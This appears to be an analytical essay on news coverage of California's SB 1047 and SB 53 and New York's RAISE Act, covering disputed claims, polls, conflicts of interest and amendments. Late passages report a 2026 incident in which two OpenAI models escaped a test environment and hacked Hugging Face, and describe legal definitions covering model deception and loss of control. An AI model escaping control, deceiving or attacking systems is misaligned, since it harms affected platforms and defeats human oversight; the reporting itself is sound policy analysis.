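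There were good reasons to drop the perjury clause, as the legislature did in August, but they don't make the claim about honest mistakes true. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argued in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* that developers would have to swear they had appropriate protections when even experts disagreed about what those were. Andreessen Horowitz conceded that perjury generally requires purposeful conduct, but objected that officers would be swearing to estimates of how much harm a model might do. The firm expected lawyers to respond by listing every imaginable risk in the certificates. Brookings also reported a worry that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause.

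### The "kill switch" and open models

In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, an opinion article Fortune published on 6 August, Li (2024) wrote that the bill's kill switch "will devastate the open-source community". She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a downloaded model if they feared that someone could delete it.

The bill's term was "full shutdown". After the June amendments, the definition listed three things that a developer had to be able to stop:

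- the training of a covered model;
- "a covered model";
- all covered model derivatives "controlled by a developer".

Only the third item mentions control, so the second could cover the model wherever it is running, including on other people's computers that its developer cannot reach. But the bill counted even unmodified copies as derivatives, so every downloaded copy could instead fall under the third item, and the developer would have no duty to shut down copies it doesn't control. Brookings calls this claim "more ambiguous" than the other three because both readings are possible, and the bill's text supports that judgment.

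The committee had introduced the ambiguity while trying to reassure open-source developers. The early June draft limited shutdown to machines held by the developer or the operator of a computing cluster. It also excluded models released on standard licence terms, but CalChamber found that wording needlessly hard to interpret. After rewriting the definition, the committee said that the open-source community could "rest easy", and Wiener wrote on 1 July that the change had made the point "crystal clear". That was an overstatement, because the legislature did not attach the control condition to the second item until August, after Li's article.

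Andreessen Horowitz based the opponents' best argument on this gap. The firm read the clause as applying to every covered model, whoever controlled it, and pointed out that a developer needed the shutdown capability before training began. A company deciding whether to give away a model that cost more than $100 million has to plan for how a court might read the clause, because the author's stated intentions offer limited protection.

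Open developers also had a problem unrelated to the switch, because the June text kept the original developer responsible for versions of a model that other people had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. The committee doubted that a developer could keep such versions safe. OpenAI said that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of text), whereas it had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked and possibly unreliable figures. Brookings adds that people can strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might find it careless to release a dangerous one. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, the law professor Mark Lemley predicted that compliance would remain a significant burden for open-source developers even after the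 amendments.

Li's reading of the shutdown clause was therefore defensible when she published it. But her forecast went well beyond what the clause justified, because no open model available at the time was large enough for the bill to cover.

News outlets mostly treated the claim as either true or false. CalChamber, the state's business lobby, promoted the article the next day in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. Lovely wrote in The Nation that Andreessen Horowitz's partners had "brazenly lied" about the bill and that the open-source claim was unsupported, but his evidence on the open-source claim was Wiener's account of what he had intended and how he had amended the bill. Hashim and Lovely relied on Wiener again in September. The AI researcher Gary Marcus was more cautious, telling Li in *Dear Fei-Fei* that "as I understand the latest version", the requirement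 did not apply to models outside the developer's control. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) presented both Li's criticism and Wiener's reference to the amendments on developer control, without saying which side was right.

### Startups and academics

Li conceded that universities' models fell below the threshold, but worried that they would exceed it if governments invested more in academic AI. She still predicted a "death knell to academic AI" and wrote of burdens on "budding coders and entrepreneurs" without telling readers that the bill would not apply to the vast majority of them. She also described the threshold as a certain amount of computing power or a cost of $100 million, when a newly trained model had to exceed both.

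Andreessen Horowitz made the fullest case that startups were at risk, and much of it was wrong. The firm noted that several startups had raised well over $100 million, but the bill's test was the computing cost of training a single model. It counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, but that figure applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. It also cited export controls from the 1990s that would have classed today's smartphones as supercomputers. At the speed the firm quotes for an iPhone 14, the phone would need about 200,000 years to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations.

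Andreessen Horowitz was right on one point that Brookings lists as a misreading, that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". The text at the time set a minimum number of operations for fine-tuning but no minimum cost, and the $10 million minimum was added in August. The practical difference was small. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, reaching the fine-tuning threshold would cost about $30 million at the same price. The fear that the bill would cover cheaper models had more basis in the spring. From the New World, a newsletter hostile to the bill, noted that an earlier draft covered models with "similar or greater performance" to the largest ones, which might have included cheaper models.

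Supporters made the opposite mistake. Wiener wrote that the bill covered "only large labs, not startups", but it had no exemption for startups, and one with enough money to train such a model would have had to comply. Goldman's report accurately stated both conditions in one sentence. It also cited a researcher at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, who pointed out that public bodies, charities or coalitions of researchers might also train a model that large.

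Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, made a version of the claim about indirect effects, warning that startups would die without free models to build on. The bill's threshold doesn't refute this warning, which depends on whether Meta and others would have stopped releasing models. Lovely quoted it as an example of hyperbole but did not address the argument.

### Corrections before and after the amendments

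| Date in 2024 | Claim, correction or change |
|---|---|
| 18 June | Assembly committee's analysis explains the threshold and denies that downloaded models will contain a kill switch |
| 19–21 June | Midha's interview; Politico reports Y Combinator's letter |
| 1 July | Wiener answers both firms |
| 6 August | Li's article |
| 15 August | Lovely's article in The Nation; an Assembly committee agrees to the main concessions |
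| 19 and 22 August | Amended texts |
| 17 September | Hashim and Lovely's article |
| 27 September | Brookings' analysis |

Accurate corrections of the jail and startup claims existed well before the amendments, but they came from the bill's author and a committee that supported it. A reporter used to balancing quotations would treat them as one side's opinion. Lovely's check appeared on the day the concessions were agreed, and Brookings' appeared six weeks later, after the perjury clause and the old standard had been removed from the bill. It is hard to say how much the false claims contributed to the concessions. Brookings says that misrepresentations influenced the final amendments because legislators changed the bill to accommodate opposition that some of these misrepresentations had generated. But it attributes the most important change, to the attorney general's powers, to a request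 from Anthropic. Newsom used none of the four claims in his veto message.

Fortune followed Li's article with another opinion piece on 15 August, in which Bengio (2024) called the bill "positive and reasonable". A list below the text recommended Li's article. Publishing both is fair treatment of a difference in values, but it left their factual disputes unresolved.

### Supporters' talking points

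Goldman quoted Wiener describing SB 1047 as "light touch", alongside critics who found it vague. Wiener's phrase is a judgment, but readers needed to know what the bill required to assess it, and few would guess that from the phrase alone. Under the June text, a developer would have had to pay for outside audits and publish its prices for access to the model, and a new regulator could have charged fees.

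One of Wiener's factual claims was wrong. He wrote in July that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs", and Goldman printed the claim without comment. According to Brookings, the bill let the state sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred, until the August amendments removed that power. Lovely reported in August that Wiener was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurred, which makes his July statement hard to explain.

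Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, likened the bill to the requirement that companies run clinical trials before selling a drug. The comparison conveys the idea of testing first, but a drug regulator examines the results and decides whether the company may sell. Under SB 1047, AI developers would have designed their own tests and needed nobody's permission. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), who also supported the bill, stressed in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that it created no licensing regime. They called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation, a phrase the Assembly committee had also used in June.

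Time reported that letter and quoted its line that dangerous AI systems face fewer regulations than sandwich shops or hairdressers. The comparison counts only regulations, so it leaves out the general law of negligence. Wiener himself had told startups in July that anyone harmed by a model, large or small, could already sue its developer.

After the veto, the socialist magazine Jacobin ran an article by Lovely headlined *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*. His earlier article in The Nation had ended by setting "AI's capitalists" against civil society, workers and the public. Companies did lobby hard, and their financial interest was plain. But the opponents also included academics at the University of California and Caltech with their own objections, while Musk, who owned an AI company, backed the bill. Opponents made the same kind of claim about the bill's supporters, with From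 the New World describing the bill as serving "AI Doom's billionaire donors". Both versions are strategy frames, which offer a speaker's motive in place of an answer to the argument.

Fortune's headline used Wiener's comparison of the dispute to the rival gangs in *West Side Story*, but in the article Goldman objected that the comparison hid the seriousness of the issues. Improve the News, a news aggregator, reduced the debate to two paragraphs, neither of which gave the bill's threshold. One was about companies spreading fear for profit and the other about regulations that would "snuff out the AI industry".

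### Rival opinion polls

Both sides claimed public support. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, polled Californians three times and found that support for the bill rose from about 59 percent in July to 70 percent in late August. Two of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety and an affiliate of the Economic Security Project, also had polls to cite. CalChamber's own poll found more opposition than support.

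| Poll | What the question told people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, Californians, late August | Developers of advanced AI would have to run safety tests, and would be liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions | About 70% support, give or take 4 points |
| David Binder Research for the Center for AI Safety, Californians | Companies would have to test the most powerful systems and add "reasonable safeguards" against disasters such as a power grid shutdown or biological weapons | 77% support |
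| YouGov for the Economic Security Project, registered voters across the United States | Nearly the same description | 78% support |
| CalChamber | A new state agency would decide how companies could develop AI, and small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines | 28% support, 46% oppose, 26% neutral |

A newspaper could have used the first poll to report that seven in ten Californians wanted the law, and the last poll to report that opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to two. Many respondents had probably never heard of SB 1047 and knew little about it beyond what was in the question.

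CalChamber's poll question was the least accurate. It said small startups could be fined tens of millions of dollars, but only a company that had spent at least $100 million on computing for one model could have faced such a fine, and that could hardly be a small startup. The question described the fines as punishment for disobeying "state bureaucrats", but developers would have written their own safety plans. It also said that some people expected such rules to drive companies out of the state, and gave no argument for the rules. In effect, CalChamber reported the public's reaction to the startup claim it had put in the question.

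The supporters' poll questions described the bill's duties more accurately, but they mentioned catastrophes and left out costs and objections. Two also referred to "California companies", although the bill covered any developer doing business in the state. Few people will oppose reasonable safeguards against biological weapons. These polls show that the bill's aim was popular, but they are weaker evidence of what people thought of its particular provisions or would think after hearing the other side.

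Lovely's *All My Coverage of California AI Safety Bill SB 1047* lists, under 28 August, an article for The American Prospect headlined "Tech Industry Uses Push Poll to Stop California AI Bill". A push poll is a campaign message presented as a survey, and CalChamber's question comes close to being one. Two weeks earlier, Lovely had written in The Nation that the bill had "statewide popular support", without giving the wording of any poll or saying who had paid for it.

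### Who disclosed what

Li had founded a startup valued at $1 billion, and Andreessen Horowitz was one of its investors. Fortune's page for her article describes her as a computer scientist and the "Godmother of AI" but does not mention the company. Lovely reported the investment nine days later in The Nation. On 26 August, Fortune (2024) still introduced her as a Stanford computer scientist and former Google researcher in a news report that said Pelosi and other members of Congress agreed with her. Pelosi's statement called Li California's leading AI academic.

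Reporters looked more closely at the money behind supporters. Goldman reported that Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety and had ties to effective altruism, a movement strongly concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. She also reported that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, advised Musk's xAI. In the same article she described Li only as a "Stanford professor", although she may not have known of the investment in July. Fortune did disclose a political interest among opponents, reporting in August that Wiener was eyeing Pelosi's seat in Congress and that Pelosi's daughter might run against him. Lovely reported that the daughter of Zoe Lofgren, a Silicon Valley congresswoman who opposed the bill, worked on Google's legal team.

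Hashim and Lovely used such connections to trace the claims from Andreessen Horowitz to Li, then to members of Congress, Pelosi and finally OpenAI. The later steps are well documented, since Pelosi cited Li and the members of Congress, and OpenAI cited Pelosi. The evidence for the first step is that Li and the firm made similar arguments and shared a financial interest, and Li could have reached her view independently. Lofgren also had her own arguments. In a letter of 7 August published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she objected that there were no standard tests yet for whether a model could cause critical harm.

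Fortune should have disclosed Li's tie to the investors, because readers took her for a disinterested academic. Disclosure would not have shown them whether she was right, though, and her argument about the shutdown clause was stronger than the journalists who exposed the tie acknowledged.

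## California's SB 53 in 2025: coverage of the narrower law that passed

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second AI safety bill, on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed the first, SB 1047. The law mainly requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

### What SB 53 requires

The law covers two tiers of developers, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators. A frontier developer is anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same compute threshold as SB 1047. A large frontier developer is one that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, and most of the law's duties apply to these companies.

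A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it tests its models for catastrophic risk, responds to the risks it finds and protects unreleased models from theft. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses.

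SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

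Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model can count without an injury, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage these risks, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million.

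SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's requirements to take reasonable care, hire auditors and be able to shut models down. It also sets no standard for the framework, so a company with a weak framework can comply as long as it follows that framework and doesn't mislead anyone about it.

An earlier draft of SB 53 was stricter. According to the committee, legislators answered opponents' concerns by dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030, removing contractors from the whistleblower protections, and lowering the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. They also made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause harm.

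### "Sweeping" or "tailored"

The New York Times' *California governor signs sweeping AI law* (2025) described the law as one of the strongest sets of AI regulations in the country. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* suggested it was much milder. The committee's description of the bill as "very light-touch" was closer to KQED's. But both descriptions could be accurate, since a light law can still be among the strongest in a country with few AI regulations.

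Politico's coverage of the signing was partly about political careers. *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025), which a blog reposted, called the law a "highly-visible victory for Wiener", who was running for Pelosi's seat in Congress, and suggested that it could help set Newsom apart from President Trump before the 2028 election. Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025) reported that Wiener had tailored the bill to win Newsom's support. A local site, the San Francisco Public Press, gave the plainest account of a concession. The headline of Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) added that the law "Trades Away Safety and Liability Provisions".

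The description of SB 53 as a "first" came from the governor's office, which called the law "first-in-the-nation" in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Politico and Bloomberg Law both used a version of the phrase in their headlines. Tech Brew's *What California's landmark AI law means for US tech regulation* (2025) more precisely called it the first US law aimed specifically at catastrophic risks from frontier models.

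The table applies the reading questions to eight full reports. Three are the reports by the Times, KQED and Politico. The other five are AP's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Landmark Bill Creating AI Safety Measures* (2025), Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025), Gutierrez's *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* in the Los Angeles Times, Nolan's *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (2025) in Fortune, and Lima-Strong's explainer *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (2025) on the website Tech Policy Press.

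| Report | First person quoted | Who is covered, as reported | Main provisions reported | Winner or loser named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Wiener | "The most advanced AI companies" | Disclosure, whistleblower protection | None, but an industry "war" against states |
| KQED | Newsom | "Large model developers like Anthropic and Open AI" | Disclosure, CalCompute | None |
| Politico | Newsom | "Some AI developers" | Disclosure, incident reports, whistleblower protection, CalCompute | Wiener wins |
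| AP | Newsom | Models above a computing threshold, no figure | Disclosure, incident reports, whistleblower protection, public cloud, $1 million fine | None |
| Axios | Newsom | "Large AI developers" | Disclosure, incident reports, whistleblower protection, public cloud | None |
| Gutierrez | Wiener | "Large AI companies" | Disclosure, incident reports, whistleblower protection, penalties up to $1 million | None |
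| Nolan | Newsom | $500 million revenue and very costly models, according to a supporter | Disclosure, incident reports, whistleblower protection, CalCompute, penalties | California and the AI industry win, according to a supporter |
| Lima-Strong | Wiener | A computing threshold, no figure; $500 million revenue for "large" developers | Disclosure, public reporting of incidents, whistleblower protection, CalCompute | Campaigners win, according to one of them |

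Governor Newsom is the subject of seven of the eight headlines, and every report quotes either him or Wiener first. Five reports printed Newsom's line from the press release, "This legislation strikes that balance." With that line, Newsom kept the frame of innovation versus safety and claimed that the law had settled the trade-off. Wiener rejected the frame in the Times, saying that innovation and safety "are not mutually exclusive".

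Only two of the eight reports on SB 53 gave its $500 million revenue threshold, and none gave its compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Five of the seven reports on SB 1047 had given that bill's $100 million threshold. One likely reason is that opponents of SB 1047 had disputed its threshold, while fewer people were arguing about thresholds in 2025. Bloomberg Law explained both of SB 53's tiers in its second paragraph, though without the compute figure.

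Six of these eight reports mentioned CalCompute, a proposed public computing cloud that none of the seven reports on SB 1047 had mentioned. It suited stories that presented the law as balanced, and the governor's office listed it under "Innovation". The law only sets up a group to design the cloud, and only if the legislature provides the money, but AP wrote that it "establishes a public cloud for researchers", and Axios was nearly as definite.

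Nolan came closest to checking a disputed claim. She quoted Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz warning that the law "risks squeezing out startups", then a co-sponsor replying that most obligations don't apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue. The law's text supports the reply, so Nolan could have stated it as fact. She also left out the start of McCune's statement, where he credited the bill with "thoughtful provisions" for startups. Lima-Strong included that part.

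Readers also learned little about what companies would have to report. Gutierrez gave cyberattacks and unsafe behaviour by autonomous systems as examples of reportable incidents, and Politico gave a similar list. Neither explained that a cyberattack generally had to cause catastrophic harm, or a loss of control had to injure someone, before companies had to report it. Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Report Rules* (2025) reported that contractors would receive whistleblower protection, although legislators had removed that protection from the bill weeks earlier.

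### Companies and experts as character witnesses

Five of the eight reports quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praising the law. Anthropic had endorsed the bill near the end of the legislative session, when it could still have failed, so the endorsement is evidence that one developer found the rules acceptable. One reason, according to AP, was that Anthropic thought the law made official what many companies already did voluntarily. If so, the law would change little for those companies, and Anthropic's view doesn't show whether their existing practices are good enough.

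Reports differed on where the other companies stood. Axios wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, while Politico wrote that OpenAI and Meta had not publicly opposed it. KQED wrote that "other AI developers got behind Wiener's effort", but the only evidence it gave was a statement from Meta. Politico dated that statement to after the signing, when it could no longer affect whether the bill became law. Lima-Strong reported that trade groups whose members included some of these companies had urged a veto. Almost a year later, Fortune reported that OpenAI had lobbied against the bill.

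KQED's report focused mostly on approval of the law rather than its provisions. It quoted Newsom, Wiener, Anthropic, Meta, campaigners and a business group, but described the law in two sentences and mentioned neither incident reports nor penalties. Most of the other reports described the provisions first and the endorsements later. The New York Times didn't mention Anthropic, so its report made the industry appear united against state regulation.

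After the 2024 veto, Governor Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes to lead a group on regulating frontier models. Their June 2025 report discussed transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Senator Scott Wiener's office cited it in July in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The governor's office and one of the bill's sponsors also cited it on the day of the signing, the sponsor in the Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025).

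Gutierrez wrote that the group's work "became the basis for SB 53". The committee made a narrower claim, that the bill incorporated "some of" the recommendations. In the governor's press release, the three experts said that the law "moves us towards" the principle of "trust but verify". Legislators had just removed the compulsory audits, which would have provided much of that verification, and none of the eight reports mentioned the removal. In 2024, AP had noted Li's opposition to SB 1047, but it now called her an "AI pioneer" and didn't mention that opposition.

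Reporters also missed a possible inconsistency in Newsom's position. He had faulted SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, but SB 53 also covers only very large ones, and its main duties apply only to companies with high revenue. Lima-Strong quoted the complaint and later described the new thresholds, but didn't connect them. Newsom might have answered that a duty to publish is a smaller burden than a duty of care, or that a state department will recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027. Neither answer addresses his point about small, dangerous models.

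### Was there less coverage than in 2024?

Nobody seems to have counted articles about the two bills, so any claim that SB 53 received less attention is an impression. The change in tone is easier to see, because no Hollywood actors appear in the eight reports and nobody in them predicts that SB 53 will drive companies out of California.

The weaker bill is the best explanation, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the quieter opposition. Legislators cut the audits and penalties in response to opponents, who then had less to fight. Some resistance remained in the legislature, where the Senate approved the final text 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). None of the eight reports gave a vote count.

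The industry was also still spending on politics. The New York Times reported that Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had pledged $200 million to political committees in August, and it presented SB 53 as one episode in a national campaign against state laws. Reporters still had a conflict to cover, but it was no longer mainly about this bill.

There is little evidence that other news crowded out coverage of SB 53. AP noted that California's legislature also passed bills on children's chatbots and AI at work that year, but SB 1047 had competed with other AI bills for attention too, and it got far more publicity than they did.

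### The first year in force

The first detailed criticism after the signing concerned whistleblowers. In late December, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualified for protection. Readers of September coverage that said the law protected "AI workers" would not have known this.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" risk for cybersecurity, so the group argued that the company's own framework required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, and that it believed this one couldn't. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

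Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, explained both readings, which was necessary because SB 53 turns a company's own promises into legal duties. Fortune later moved OpenAI's denial higher in the story and changed the headline to make clear that the company disputed the accusation. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and there has since been no sign of a lawsuit or fine under SB 53.

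Reporters can see little of how companies comply, partly because SB 53 exempts incident reports, whistleblower complaints and companies' summaries of internal risks from California's public records law. The state's first annual summary of incidents, with company names removed, is not due until January 2027. Until then, reporters have to rely on what companies publish, what employees leak and failures visible to the public.

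In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The incident triggered no disclosure rule, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, examined OpenAI's motives closely. The article's one outside expert, Darren Kimura, argued that stricter rules might protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might also be necessary. Kimura runs a company specialising in AI control systems, so he may have his own interest in such rules. The article also gave the law's revenue threshold, main duties and both reporting deadlines, which is more detail than any of the eight signing reports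 included. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, a September article for the San Francisco site Mission Local, reported that Wiener considered the gap a mistake.

Newsom signed two AI auditing bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets up a system of independent organisations to assess AI models, and the state has until 2028 to decide how they qualify. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. CIO Dive, a trade publication, summarised both but misidentified SB 813's author, the state senator Jerry McNerney, as a member of Congress. Ramos, in a local television report, credited the governor's office with the claim that these were the nation's first such standards. Most outlets did not attribute the same claim about SB 53. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026)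 relayed the governor's statement.

National reports of these two laws are harder to find than reports of SB 53's signing, though this is based on searches, not a count of articles. Newsom signed a package of laws on children and chatbots the next day, which may have drawn attention away. The same searches suggest that routine compliance with SB 53 received much less coverage than its passage, and that interest returned mainly when OpenAI's models broke out.

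That incident also brought back the argument over SB 1047. On 18 September, CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that the governor was reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. In November, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (2026), a long study by Marta Ziosi, Cuéllar and eleven others of how to implement SB 53. Around the start of December, the attorney general and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* described the bill as "speed limits".

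## New York's RAISE Act: a safety law reported through money, elections and federal power

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was the second American state law on frontier models, after California's SB 53. The legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed it on 19 December on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it, and the rewritten law takes effect on 1 January 2027. By the time she signed, an industry-funded political committee was opposing one of the law's sponsors in his run for Congress, and President Trump had ordered his government to challenge state AI laws in court.

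### The bill that passed and the law that takes effect

The June bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models and barred them from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model acting criminally without meaningful human involvement.

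A New York governor can sign a bill as passed after agreeing on "chapter amendments" with legislators, who then pass a second bill to change the first. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Hochul opened the talks on the RAISE Act with a text nearly identical to SB 53, and that legislators negotiated some stricter terms back in. In her signing memo, quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the June bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The talks produced the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

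| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No ban, but large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
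| What to report within 72 hours | Critical harm, and events such as theft of a model or failure of its safeguards if they show a greater risk of it | Catastrophic harm, theft or loss of control that kills or injures someone, and some deception by a model |
| Registration | None | Large developers register with a new state office, renew every two years and pay for its running costs |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

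As in California, the reporting deadline falls to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, and smaller frontier developers must report incidents too. The fines in the table apply only to large developers.

The June text was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after the signing, unless the amendment came first. According to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*, Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March, so the stricter June text seems to have been formally in force for eight days.

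### Reports of the signing

The table applies the reading questions to five full reports: City & State's, WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence* (2025), Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), Engadget's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act* and Gizmodo's *New York State Just Put Itself on a Legal Collision Course*. None comes from a wire agency or national newspaper, so they are weaker evidence of what most readers saw than the California samples are.

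| Report | First person quoted on the law | Who is covered, as reported | Changes from the June bill, as reported | Winner or loser named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City & State | Hochul | A revenue test, no figure | Revenue replaces computing cost; ban on releasing unsafe models dropped | Legislators got "some wins" |
| WAMC | Gounardes, a sponsor | "Developers of new AI models" | Ban on releasing unsafe models dropped | None |
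| Axios | Hochul | "The most advanced AI models" | Text moved closer to SB 53, no details | Sponsors beat "AI oligarchs" and Trump, according to one of them |
| Engadget | Nobody | "Large AI developers" | Fines cut by nine-tenths | None |
| Gizmodo | Nobody | Companies above $500 million in revenue | None | None, but New York is on a "collision course" with Trump |

Readers needed both City & State and Engadget to learn of the three largest cuts: the release ban, the computing-cost test and the fines. None of the five fully reported the change in what counts as an incident. City & State came closest, reporting that the June bill would also have made companies report threats they believed to be imminent. Four of the five mentioned Trump's executive order, but only Gizmodo gave a figure for who the law covers, and none gave the compute threshold.

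The timing excuses some of this. Legislators did not introduce the amendment until January, so on 19 December reporters had to describe a law whose final wording was still unpublished. They relied on officials, who had reasons to be selective. The sponsors' press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), announced that the law "increases fines to $3 million dollars for repeat violations". That is more than California's maximum of $1 million, but far less than the $30 million that the same sponsors had got through the legislature. The release did not mention the reduction or the lost ban.

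Some mistakes came from combining the two versions. Gizmodo paired the new revenue threshold with "critical harm", a term from the June bill, and did not mention that there had been a deal. Axios wrote that the law covers "both big and small models", but it covers big and small developers of very large models. Bloomberg Law's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) opened by reporting that developers "will be liable for cyberattacks and other destructive events". Neither version made a developer liable simply because someone used its model in an attack. The amended law penalizes developers for failing to publish, report, tell the truth or follow their own frameworks.

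Coverage of the RAISE Act also framed the debate as innovation versus safety. Before the signing, TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* contrasted supporters who saw the bill as a necessary guardrail with critics who feared it would slow innovation. WAMC quoted Andrew Gounardes, the state senator who co-sponsored the bill, as saying that innovation and safety "don't have to be at odds", much as Wiener had argued in California. More usefully, WAMC took two sentences to name the provision that industry lobbyists wanted removed, quote it and report that Hochul agreed.

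When the amendment became public, journalists drew opposite conclusions. The San Francisco Public Press called it a "move to gut and rewrite" the law, and found that the provisions taken from SB 53 were about a 95 percent match for California's text. On the day Hochul signed it, the regulatory news service MLex ran the headline *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). The text supports both readings, because the amendment added registration, fees, regular risk summaries and a new office but removed the only rule that could have kept a model off the market. MLex's summary described only the additions. That tells compliance officers what they need to know, but it misleads anyone asking whether the law became stricter.

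The Public Press gave the most thorough account of the amendment, but it overstated how far reporting had been narrowed when it wrote that companies would have to report only incidents that lead to deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses. As in California, developers must also report some kinds of deception by a model even if nobody is hurt, and large developers must regularly summarise the risks from models they use internally. The amendment did still narrow reporting. The June bill would have required a report within 72 hours if a thief copied a dangerous model, while the amended law requires one only if somebody is hurt as a result.

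### Alex Bores and the committee that opposed him

Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state Assembly and a former engineer at the data company Palantir, announced in October 2025 that he was running for the Manhattan seat in Congress held by Jerry Nadler, a retiring Democrat. Most of the district's voters are Democrats, so the main contest was the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026. Apart from the other candidates, Bores's main opponent was Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with a candidate). Its donors include Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale.

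A week before the vote, an AP report in Newsday said the committee had spent more than $7 million on advertisements against Bores. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* later reported a figure of roughly $8 million. The advertisements were not necessarily about AI rules. According to a summary by the aggregator Particle News, opponents attacked Bores over his past at Palantir and his donations from the industry. He replied, according to the same summary, that he had left the firm over its immigration work.

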